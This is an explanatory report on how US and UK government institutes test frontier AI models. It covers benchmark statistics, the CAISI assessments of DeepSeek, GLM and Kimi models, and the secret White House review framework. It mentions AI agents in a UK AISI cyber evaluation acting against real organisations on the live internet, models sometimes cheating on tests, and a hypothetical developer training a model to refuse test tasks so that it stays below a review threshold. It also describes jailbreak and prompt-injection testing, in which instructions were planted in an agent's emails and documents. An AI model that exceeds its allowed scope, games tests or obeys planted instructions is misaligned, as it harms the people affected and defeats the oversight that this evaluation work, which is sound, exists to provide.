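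- The first model always solves the same 120 tasks and always fails the other 80. A second run will give 60 per cent again, so its benchmark accuracy has no margin at all. Its generalized accuracy still has a margin of 7 points, because a different 200 tasks might have suited it better or worse.
- The model has a 60 per cent chance on every task. A single run now has a margin of 7 points even for the fixed benchmark. Ten runs of each task would cut it to about 2 points, for both kinds of accuracy.

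Repeated runs thus remove the random variation in a model's answers but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. When NIST analysed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, the usual formula gave margins of error that were too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed questions) and about right for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of questions). Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Someone choosing a model for new work should care about the wider population, and a lead that is significant only on the fixed questions does not show which model is better for that work.

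NIST also tried the generalized linear mixed model, a method common in other fields. In its simplest form, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, both on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. If they are equal, the chance is 50 per cent, and if the ability is one unit higher, it is 73 per cent. The method gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods did, but it requires more assumptions about the data, only some of which testers can check.

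It also revealed differences that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83 per cent on two kinds of task, word problems about simple tables and questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models did much better on some table problems than on others, but were fairly consistent when the same problem was repeated. Their results varied more when a logic question was repeated. The Princeton researchers wanted testers to look for that kind of unreliability, and NIST had published a way to measure it before the researchers' comments were due.

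If the 200 tasks are 20 small variations on each of ten problems, they may carry little more information than ten tasks would, and the true margin could be as wide as 30 points. A statistical margin also doesn't cover errors caused by a wrong answer key or a poorly written prompt. The gap between the American and British teams on the reading test came from their instructions, so more questions would not have closed it.

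### Testing on data that developers have not seen

These calculations assume that the model hasn't seen the questions before. In July 2026 NIST opened the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testing service meant to guarantee this. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the service, separately from the Center. NIST (2026) invites data providers, such as laboratories with unpublished images, to supply a dataset and a task and learn how well leading models do on their problem. Model providers can submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST plans to publish the scores by name, with their uncertainty.

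The service started with three tests and results from one model. The tests involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in video, and NIST says all three involve analysing images. None resembles the hacking and weapons tests the Center runs for national security. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks in four phases, but has set no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many people take part.

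The ambition is reasonable, because NIST has done something similar with face recognition since the early 2000s. Developers send in compiled software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against photographs the developers have never seen, including visa and police photographs. In 2018 the best software failed to find a matching photograph in 0.2 per cent of searches, down from 4 per cent in 2014. A 2019 report covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that, in one-to-one comparisons, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Buyers could hardly have learned this from companies' own tests on their own photographs.

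Face recognition is much easier to test, though. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and NIST usually knows which. The software does one job, so a few error rates describe most of what a buyer needs to know. NIST also holds the software, so the test photographs never leave its building. A frontier developer may refuse to hand over a model that was very expensive to train, in which case the test data has to go to the developer's servers.

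NIST warns in its *FAQs* that people should not expect the first results to hold for new data and tasks, though some generalization may become possible when there are many more datasets and tasks. For now, the service can show that a model reads a certain kind of image well, but it would need far more tests to produce a general ranking of models.

### Standards take longer than models

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. The comment period alone for AI 800-2 lasted 60 days. American developers release models at a similar pace. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, gaps of 97 and 29 days.

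By early December 2026, AI 800-2 had been in draft for about ten months, long enough for five model releases at Z.ai's pace. AI 800-1 first appeared more than two years earlier, in July 2024. The uplift guide cannot reasonably be final before its comment period ends in February 2027. If NIST then takes four months to revise it, about the time between the first comments on AI 800-1 and its second draft, the next version will come out in June 2027. An ISO standard usually takes three years, so many generations of models would come out while one was being written.

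Some parts of a testing standard go out of date sooner than others. The formula for a margin of error will still work on next year's models, but a list of hacking tasks may not, because the models may solve all of them. A token limit that is large enough for one generation of models can be too small for the next. The obvious remedy is to put the lasting parts, such as how to report attempts, uncertainty and safeguards, in a standard that changes rarely, and to keep the tasks in a separate set that testers replace often.

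CONSORT, the checklist medical journals have shared since 1996 for reporting randomized trials, is a good precedent. It has needed only a few revisions, while the drugs have changed constantly. The face recognition tests are an even closer match. When people began wearing masks in 2020, NIST drew digital masks onto photographs it already had, reran 89 algorithms, and had the results ready to publish by July. It could do this in a few months because it had to change only the pictures.

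There is also a legal reason for the split. When a federal regulation incorporates a standard, it incorporates one particular edition, and later revisions don't apply until the agency amends the regulation. If the tasks were part of the standard, changes to them would have to wait for that amendment too. NIST can also date its editions, as it does with its classification of attacks on machine learning. The latest draft is numbered "e2026", so readers can see which year's knowledge it contains.

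But the general part of a standard can become too general. In August 2026 NIST published a draft called AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for building a custom assessment of any AI system. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents this flexibility as its main attraction. The method may well help a hospital and a bank design sensible tests, but it won't make their results comparable, and two developers who each used it could end up with entirely different tests.

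Methods also change more than the remedy allows for. A guide for chatbots written in 2023 would have had little reason to discuss sandboxes or whether an agent behaves the same way over a long task. If only the standard goes through public comment, whoever chooses the new tasks can make the test easier or harder without outsiders noticing. Publishing the old tasks after they are replaced would let outsiders check for this.

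The mixed models in AI 800-3 could help link scores on new tasks to scores on old ones. Once a few AI models have attempted both sets of tasks, testers can estimate the difficulty of each task and put all the scores on one scale, much as exam boards keep grades steady from year to year. Estimating difficulty requires real results. On a benchmark of advanced science questions, NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models.

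The remedy works least well for uplift studies, because their findings go out of date. In a 2025 study by the research group Active Site, beginners attempted laboratory work with and without AI systems. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the AI systems had often given incorrect advice. By 2026 newer models were giving more accurate advice, so the original result may understate what a beginner could do now. Replacing the task would not fix that. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with new volunteers, or score the newer models' advice and guess how much of it a beginner could put into practice.

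## How the government tests a frontier model

The Center began testing before NIST had finished its guides. By 5 May 2026, when AI 800-2 was still a draft, the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It has published only a small share of them, mostly on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The public record describes these tests, which needed no one's cooperation, in detail, but includes little about pre-deployment tests of American models.

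### The agreements

According to ANSI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), the two companies agreed in August 2024 to give the Center, then called AISI, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

On 5 May 2026 the Center, by then renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted the five companies as all the major American labs, which leaves out Meta. According to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, reports had emerged the day before the announcement that the White House was considering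 clearance of new models before release.

CAISI says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where a weapons scientist could presumably check a model's answers against secret knowledge without revealing it to the developer.

Staff from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, among others. The group dates from November 2024, and CAISI says its role is to bring in experts' feedback. The newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* instead describes it as a new task force that will do the evaluating itself.

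The same article argues that the market should produce the tests and that compulsory government tests would slow American developers. The worry about delay is weak while testing is voluntary, because the Center can't stop a developer from releasing a model before testing is finished.

The figure of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because CAISI hasn't said how many models the evaluations covered, how many took place before release, or how long they took. A two-day check may count the same as a six-week study. The administration also kept the details of the agreements private, so outsiders don't know how early a developer must give access to a model or whether it must report later changes.

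### A test from start to finish

Once a developer has agreed to testing, it has to give the testers access to the model. In its published comparisons, the Center used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. This is convenient for both sides, but the testers have to trust the company about which version they are testing.

Testers can get access too late for it to be much use. Suppose a developer gives them access to its model ten days before the planned release. If the testers need two days to connect their tools, five to run long agent tasks and three to read the transcripts, they finish on release day. That leaves no time for them to repeat a suspicious result or for the developer to fix a problem. The public may not see the results until after the release. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before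 deployment, but published their reports four weeks after Anthropic's release and 13 days after OpenAI's.

The model can also change after the test. Developers often keep training until shortly before release, so testers may get an earlier snapshot, as UK AISI did when it checked Claude Opus 4.5 for misaligned behavior. Further training can change a model's knowledge, and a new filter can change which questions it answers. Testers could catch a large change in ability by rerunning 50 of their tasks on the released version, though the margin of error would be up to 14 percentage points.

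Missing information causes subtler mistakes. If testers don't know that a separate filter blocks questions about viruses, they may conclude that the model lacks information about virology. If they don't know what was in the training data, they can't tell whether the model solved a problem or reproduced a memorized answer.

The testers then choose tests for the threats they care about, which for the Center are mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Tests that are too easy or too hard waste the limited time because every model gets nearly the same score.

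Elicitation takes more judgement. In the Center's tests, custom wording supplied by the Chinese developer Z.ai raised its GLM-5.2 model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 per cent. For agents, results also depend on how much computing the test allows. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits changed models' measured ability and how fast the frontier appeared to move.

The Center sets its agent budgets in "weighted tokens", because an agent resends much of its conversation to the model at every step and a plain count would mostly measure the repetition. Text the model writes counts in full, distinct text it reads counts at 23 per cent, and everything sent to it, including repeats, counts at a further 2 per cent. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 distinct ones and receives 20 million in all has used 715,000 weighted tokens (200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000). The Center allows half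 a million or a million weighted tokens per task on most of its agent tests.

Testing an agent that can hack is risky. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a routine cyber evaluation. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of them an agent had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. It contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, and in October it described changes to the security of its tests.

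Scores can mislead even when a program assigns them. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. A model earns credit for up to 16 steps, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Partial credit makes the test more informative, but a reader may think a score of 30 per cent means that the model broke into Chrome 30 per cent of the time, when it may never have completed an attack. Testers also have to read transcripts, partly because models sometimes cheat.

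After scoring, the Center tells the developer what it found. In September 2025 CAISI (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made security improvements because of its work with UK AISI. OpenAI wrote that the Center had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the agent's computer session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Reporting flaws to the developer is probably the most useful thing a voluntary test can do, since the developer can fix them and wants to. But a fix changes the model or the software around it, so someone has to test again.

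The agreements also allow testing after release. By then the developer may have added tools or changed the filters, and users will have found tricks that the testers didn't think of. A model that passed in March with a small budget may be worth retesting in September, when the same computing costs less.

### Why open weights need no permission

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and an open licence lets anyone, including a government laboratory, run them. The Center downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from the website Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not see the questions or change the model during the test.

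The drawback is that the testers must set up the model correctly without the developer's help. The Center used the settings Z.ai recommended and a compressed version of the model that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. Results for users of Z.ai's website could still differ, especially on safeguards, because a company can add filters to its own service that don't come with the weights.

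### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two months later it gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 mostly the same tests, and published the results as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The main scores from both, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
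| ExploitBench (attacks on V8) | – | 21 | – | – | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 39 | 32 | 46 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 42 | 41 | 60 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74 | 75 | 73 | 79 | 81 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | – | – | 63 | 79 | – |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 75 | 74 | 72 | 79 | 83 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 90 | 91 | 87 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
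| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 96 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 | 98 |

On two further mathematics contests all these models scored between 90 and 100.

CAISI combined the scores using the kind of statistical model that NIST had tried in AI 800-3, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

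According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two assessments differed mostly because CAISI included tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On GPQA-Diamond, CAISI and DeepSeek got the same result.

The eight-month lag therefore depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, and fell well behind only on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI wrote two of those three, so a skeptic might suspect it of picking tests that Chinese models fail. CAISI says it committed to the whole set before seeing any results. Committing in advance rules out choosing tests after the fact, but it can't show that the set fairly represents what people use models for. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, but a buyer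 who cared only about science would have seen hardly any lag.

V4 Pro may have done worse on PortBench because the questions are private, and so can't have leaked into its training. Leaks can't be the whole explanation, since the hacking puzzles are public and it did badly on them too. (CAISI estimated that 32 per cent from a subset of the puzzles.)

CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent, part of UK AISI's free testing software, and kept token budgets the same so that it could compare the models. A developer's own agent might suit its model better. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', and attributes this to its prompt, agent software and token budget. The scores therefore probably understate what each model can do at its best.

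CAISI also compared costs. It looked for an American model that was neither much weaker than V4 Pro nor much more expensive per token, and found only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks it could compare, and ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent dearer. The prices per million tokens explain some of this:

| | New input | Repeated input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
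| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input text, but much less for text the agent sends again. A job with 100,000 new input tokens, 5 million resent tokens and 50,000 output tokens costs about 42 cents with V4 Pro and 68 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so its figures leave out what a buyer would also spend on failed attempts.

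In 2025, CAISI found that earlier DeepSeek models trailed American models on both cost and performance. Seven months later, it published the opposite result on cost, which is mildly reassuring about its impartiality, since its duties include promoting American technology.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a month after the model became available to download. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall and with the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on cyber. On PortBench, the difference between GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro was within the margin of error.

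This time CAISI also tested safeguards. It sent 30 requests for help with plainly malicious hacking to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). But the model refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for working attacks without stating a criminal purpose, so an attacker could get help just by leaving out the motive. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

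In a separate test, CAISI planted instructions in an agent's emails, calendar and documents to see whether they could hijack the agent. For each model, CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks on one set of cases and measured its success on another, so that a lucky choice would not inflate the result. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model worked better. GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to these than other open models but less resistant than the closed American ones, though this comparison is less certain because it used only one kind of attack.

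The safeguard results matter less for an open model than for a closed one. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. CAISI says it didn't test any version altered this way, and calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. In the capability tests, it turned off the American models' outer filters but left every model's trained-in refusals in place, so those scores may also be a little low.

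Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on the cyber benchmark CyberGym, just above the 83.8 per cent of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

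That 54.4 is not directly comparable to the 57 that the Center measured for Mythos Preview. The two tests had the same name and a limit of 300 rounds per task, but little else in common. Z.ai ran its test in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, and credited GLM-5.3 with everything it achieved across three revisions of each task. The Center used a simpler agent and its own version of the benchmark.

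The Center published a cyber assessment on 17 September and found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, agreed that it could build complete attacks by itself, and got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, so independent checks are welcome. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for the research group Epoch AI, also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), it showed that GLM-5.3 had more than twice the previous model's ability to write attack code. The testers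 had different methods and interests, so their agreement that GLM-5.3 was a large step for open models is fairly convincing, though the exact lag behind closed models is less certain.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model before the planned release and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They could run only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted at the time.

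One of these was ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's choice, which Kimi K3 didn't manage on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models managed it on an average of 20. GLM-5.2's score was slightly higher than the 21 per cent CAISI had published six days earlier. The institutes don't explain the change, but it shows that the same laboratory's scores on the same benchmark can move by a few points.

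The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best publicly available closed models had done it in six and seven.

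One success in ten attempts shows that the model can do it, but the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent. The average number of steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind. The network was easier to attack than a real one, since it had a deliberate way through, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once someone had let it in.

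A fixed token limit may put a model that reasons at length at a disadvantage. Kimi K3 uses a lot of tokens and might have got further with a higher limit. The British institute accepts that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. But any limit favors some models, and attackers also have limited budgets. Reporting results at several limits would show whether a model was still improving when it ran out of tokens.

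UK AISI separately tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, and found them four to seven months behind closed models on cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This shorter gap limits how long the Center's pre-deployment test of an American model stays useful as a warning. If testers find in January that a closed model can write serious cyberattacks, defenders may have only until summer before an open model, whose safeguards anyone can remove, can do the same. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights.

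### Testing for buyers, and testing in confidence

The Center also uses its methods under a purchasing agreement it signed with the General Services Administration (GSA) in March 2026. The agreement supports USAi, a secure platform where federal employees can use AI to chat, write code and summarize documents. GSA wants clearer and more consistent tests of AI systems before agencies use them. According to MeriTalk, the Center will select benchmarks, interpret the results and run hands-on tests. ExecutiveGov reports that the work also includes guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards.

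A buyer needs different information from a security official. An agency that handles pension claims needs to know how often a model misses a date in a claimant's file, how long it takes, and what it costs. The agency couldn't learn this from the benchmarks in the Center's DeepSeek report. It would do better to test several models on a few hundred of its own old files, where staff already know the right answers, and to repeat the test whenever a supplier updates its model.

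But those files are full of personal information, and the agency may not be allowed to send them to a model company. Secret test questions about weapons and a developer's unreleased weights raise the same problem. On 27 March 2026 the Center signed a research agreement on this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes free software for computing on data that its owner won't share. CAISI's *Announcement* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous testing even when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential.

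OpenMined's main program, PySyft, lets a researcher send code to the data instead of collecting the data. The data's owner checks the code, runs it on its own computers and returns only the approved results. This works well if the agency can run the model itself. This is harder when one side has secret questions and the other has secret weights, because whoever runs the test sees both. The two sides would need a computer that neither can look inside, or a third party they both trust.

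Privacy also makes the test harder to check. The American, British and Singaporean teams found their scoring errors by reading transcripts and sharing code, and a system that returns only a total score would have hidden them. Someone with permission to see both sides would still need to read a sample of the answers.

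## Public and secret test criteria

The federal government keeps even the criteria for its cyber tests secret from most developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a classified threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a covered frontier model, and its developer can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

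A secret standard may still give developers some clarity. A company can prepare for questions it hasn't seen if it knows what skill they test and what the consequences of the result will be. But it can't plan a release around an unknown threshold unless an official tells it early whether its model is above or below that threshold.

### What a government can publish

A government can publish some parts of a test and withhold others:

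| Part | What outsiders could do with it | What publishing it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Repeat the test and look for mistakes | Usually little |
| Test items | Check the answers, or train a model on them | The questions, and sometimes a working attack |
| Threshold | Predict whether a model will count as covered | How to stay just below it |
| Result for one model | Compare it with other models | The model's weaknesses, or a company's release plans |
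| Reasons for a decision | Challenge a mistake, or prepare the next model better | Secret evidence or commercial information |

Driving examiners keep the route secret, but learners know which skills they need and how many faults they may make. Even a secret threshold can work. The US tax authority doesn't reveal the formula it uses to choose returns for audit, because people would adjust their returns to avoid one. Taxpayers can accept this because they can read the tax law and know roughly what an auditor will ask for. A developer outside the White House's circle, however, knows neither the threshold nor the rules of the review.

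### The August framework

Those rules are in a separate document, a voluntary framework that the order gave officials 60 days to write. The framework was to set the terms for government access to unreleased models, including terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It was also to cover "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get early access too.

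According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and a White House official said on 3 August that it was complete. The order had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so many people expected to read the framework. The official said that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official also gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results.

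The next day the White House went through the framework with companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present. A source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, so the smaller ones may have missed that discussion. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies outside the process would not get the details. Allied governments couldn't tell whether they might qualify as trusted partners.

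Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk but, according to a person familiar with the briefing, doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials reportedly want models as close to launch-ready as possible, and several parts of the administration will share the review. They will keep the models in high-security environments and log access to them. The leak included the phrase "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might lose access to their model during the review, which would be a serious drawback. It could equally refer to government employees, and outsiders can't tell which without the text.

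On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models. The non-profit Protect Democracy had requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The White House science office soon sent 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of them redacted and learned little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

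Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold everything it had found, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports, despite an agreement it had made with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the 30 records, which come to 60 pages:

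- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government offered as its record on legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules.

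The government's grounds for withholding the framework seem to have changed. In August its official implied that the document was unclassified. In October the government cited the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, as the rules sometimes allow. If part of it was classified all along, the company staff who read that part should have needed security clearances.

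The government also cited an exemption for internal deliberations and presidential communications. Courts generally don't let an agency use the deliberations part to hide a policy it has already adopted, though the presidential part can cover finished documents. The government also says it can't release any of the seven pages, which is hard to believe because the document should mostly be about confidentiality terms and intellectual property. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by early November, and the White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

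### What smaller developers object to

Nolan reports that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and that even companies that work with them aren't sure whether they could submit one. Developers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that the companies that have read the rules are big ones.

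A federal review isn't an approval, but it is reasonable to worry that a bank choosing between two models might treat it as one if only one supplier can mention a review. There is little public evidence so far that customers have switched for this reason.

Being left out of the review also spares a developer a delay of up to 30 days, which is half the time between Z.ai's last two releases. Some people told Nolan this could help companies trying to catch up. If so, the gap in the framework is a bigger problem for the public than for the developers, because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

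People who disagree about regulation have complained similarly about the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, who generally favors light regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". ARI, which wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Stan describes a coalition from the left and right that wants the framework published.

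### The June restriction on the Center's reports

The White House had already restricted what the Center could publish. On 9 June, a week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the Center, then called CAISI, to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Center was expected to keep testing internally.

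The evidence for the instruction is decent but limited. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, and the government has not published the instruction. A White House spokeswoman did not deny the report, telling the paper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took the report seriously enough to write to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let the Center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the Center's work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about unsafe models.

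The pause didn't stop all publication for long. The Center published reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between July and September. ABC News's November statement that the Center "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too sweeping a description of the months since June.

All three assessments were of Chinese models, though. Most likely, the restriction still covers American models, or at least unreleased ones, and officials made an exception for reports on foreign competitors. Nobody in the government has confirmed this. The original reason for the pause also looks weaker now that the framework is complete, unless officials count running the reviews as part of implementing the order.

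The Center had published little about individual American models before June, so the public mainly lost the reports the Center might have written on later models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May, before the order, the Department of Commerce removed without explanation the part of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

### Reasons for secrecy

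Developers who train on test questions usually want a higher score, but here a company might want a lower one, because a high score leads to a government review. Suppose the public threshold were 60 per cent and a model scored 62. Its developer could train it to refuse two or three of the test's hundred tasks and release it without a review, although it would be almost as dangerous as before.

This is a good reason to hide the test items from everyone, but a weaker reason to hide the threshold, because a developer that wants to avoid a review can decline it without cheating while the scheme is voluntary. The case for hiding the threshold would be stronger if reviews became compulsory.

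A threshold is also hard to keep secret from companies that submit many models. Suppose a large developer has scored three models at 40, 55 and 70 on its own hacking tests, and officials say that only the last is covered. The developer now knows the threshold is roughly between 55 and 70 on its own scale. A start-up whose only model scored 40 learns only that the threshold is above 40. Secrecy therefore works best against companies with the least experience of the process.

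Few critics would want the government to publish test tasks that are dangerous in themselves, such as one containing a flaw that nobody has repaired yet or a step in making a weapon. Whether to publish results is harder to decide. If a report shows that a model is unusually good at writing attacks, criminals learn which model to use, but defenders also learn what to expect. The Center accepted the risk of helping criminals when it called GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A similar report on a closed American model would probably be less useful to criminals, because its developer can watch for misuse and block accounts.

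Companies also have secrets to protect. A result for an unreleased model could reveal when it will come out and what it does badly. Publishing results only after the model's release, as the American and British institutes did in 2024, would deal with this. The government says it drew the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. It could withhold those lists and still publish the criteria for choosing from them.

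### Reasons for openness

A classified test may contain ordinary mistakes, like those the three institutes found in their arithmetic scores, and far fewer people would be able to notice them. Under the order, the director of the NSA helps set the threshold and also decides which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to giving one official both roles.

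Equal treatment is also hard to check. If officials called one company's model covered and let a rival's similar model through, outsiders could not tell whether test results or politics explained the difference. Allen argues that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before, which makes the suspicion of politics harder to dismiss. The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement, however, so Allen goes too far in writing that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. Still, Forlini reports that the government effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June by subjecting them to export controls, so a developer may wonder how voluntary the reviews are.

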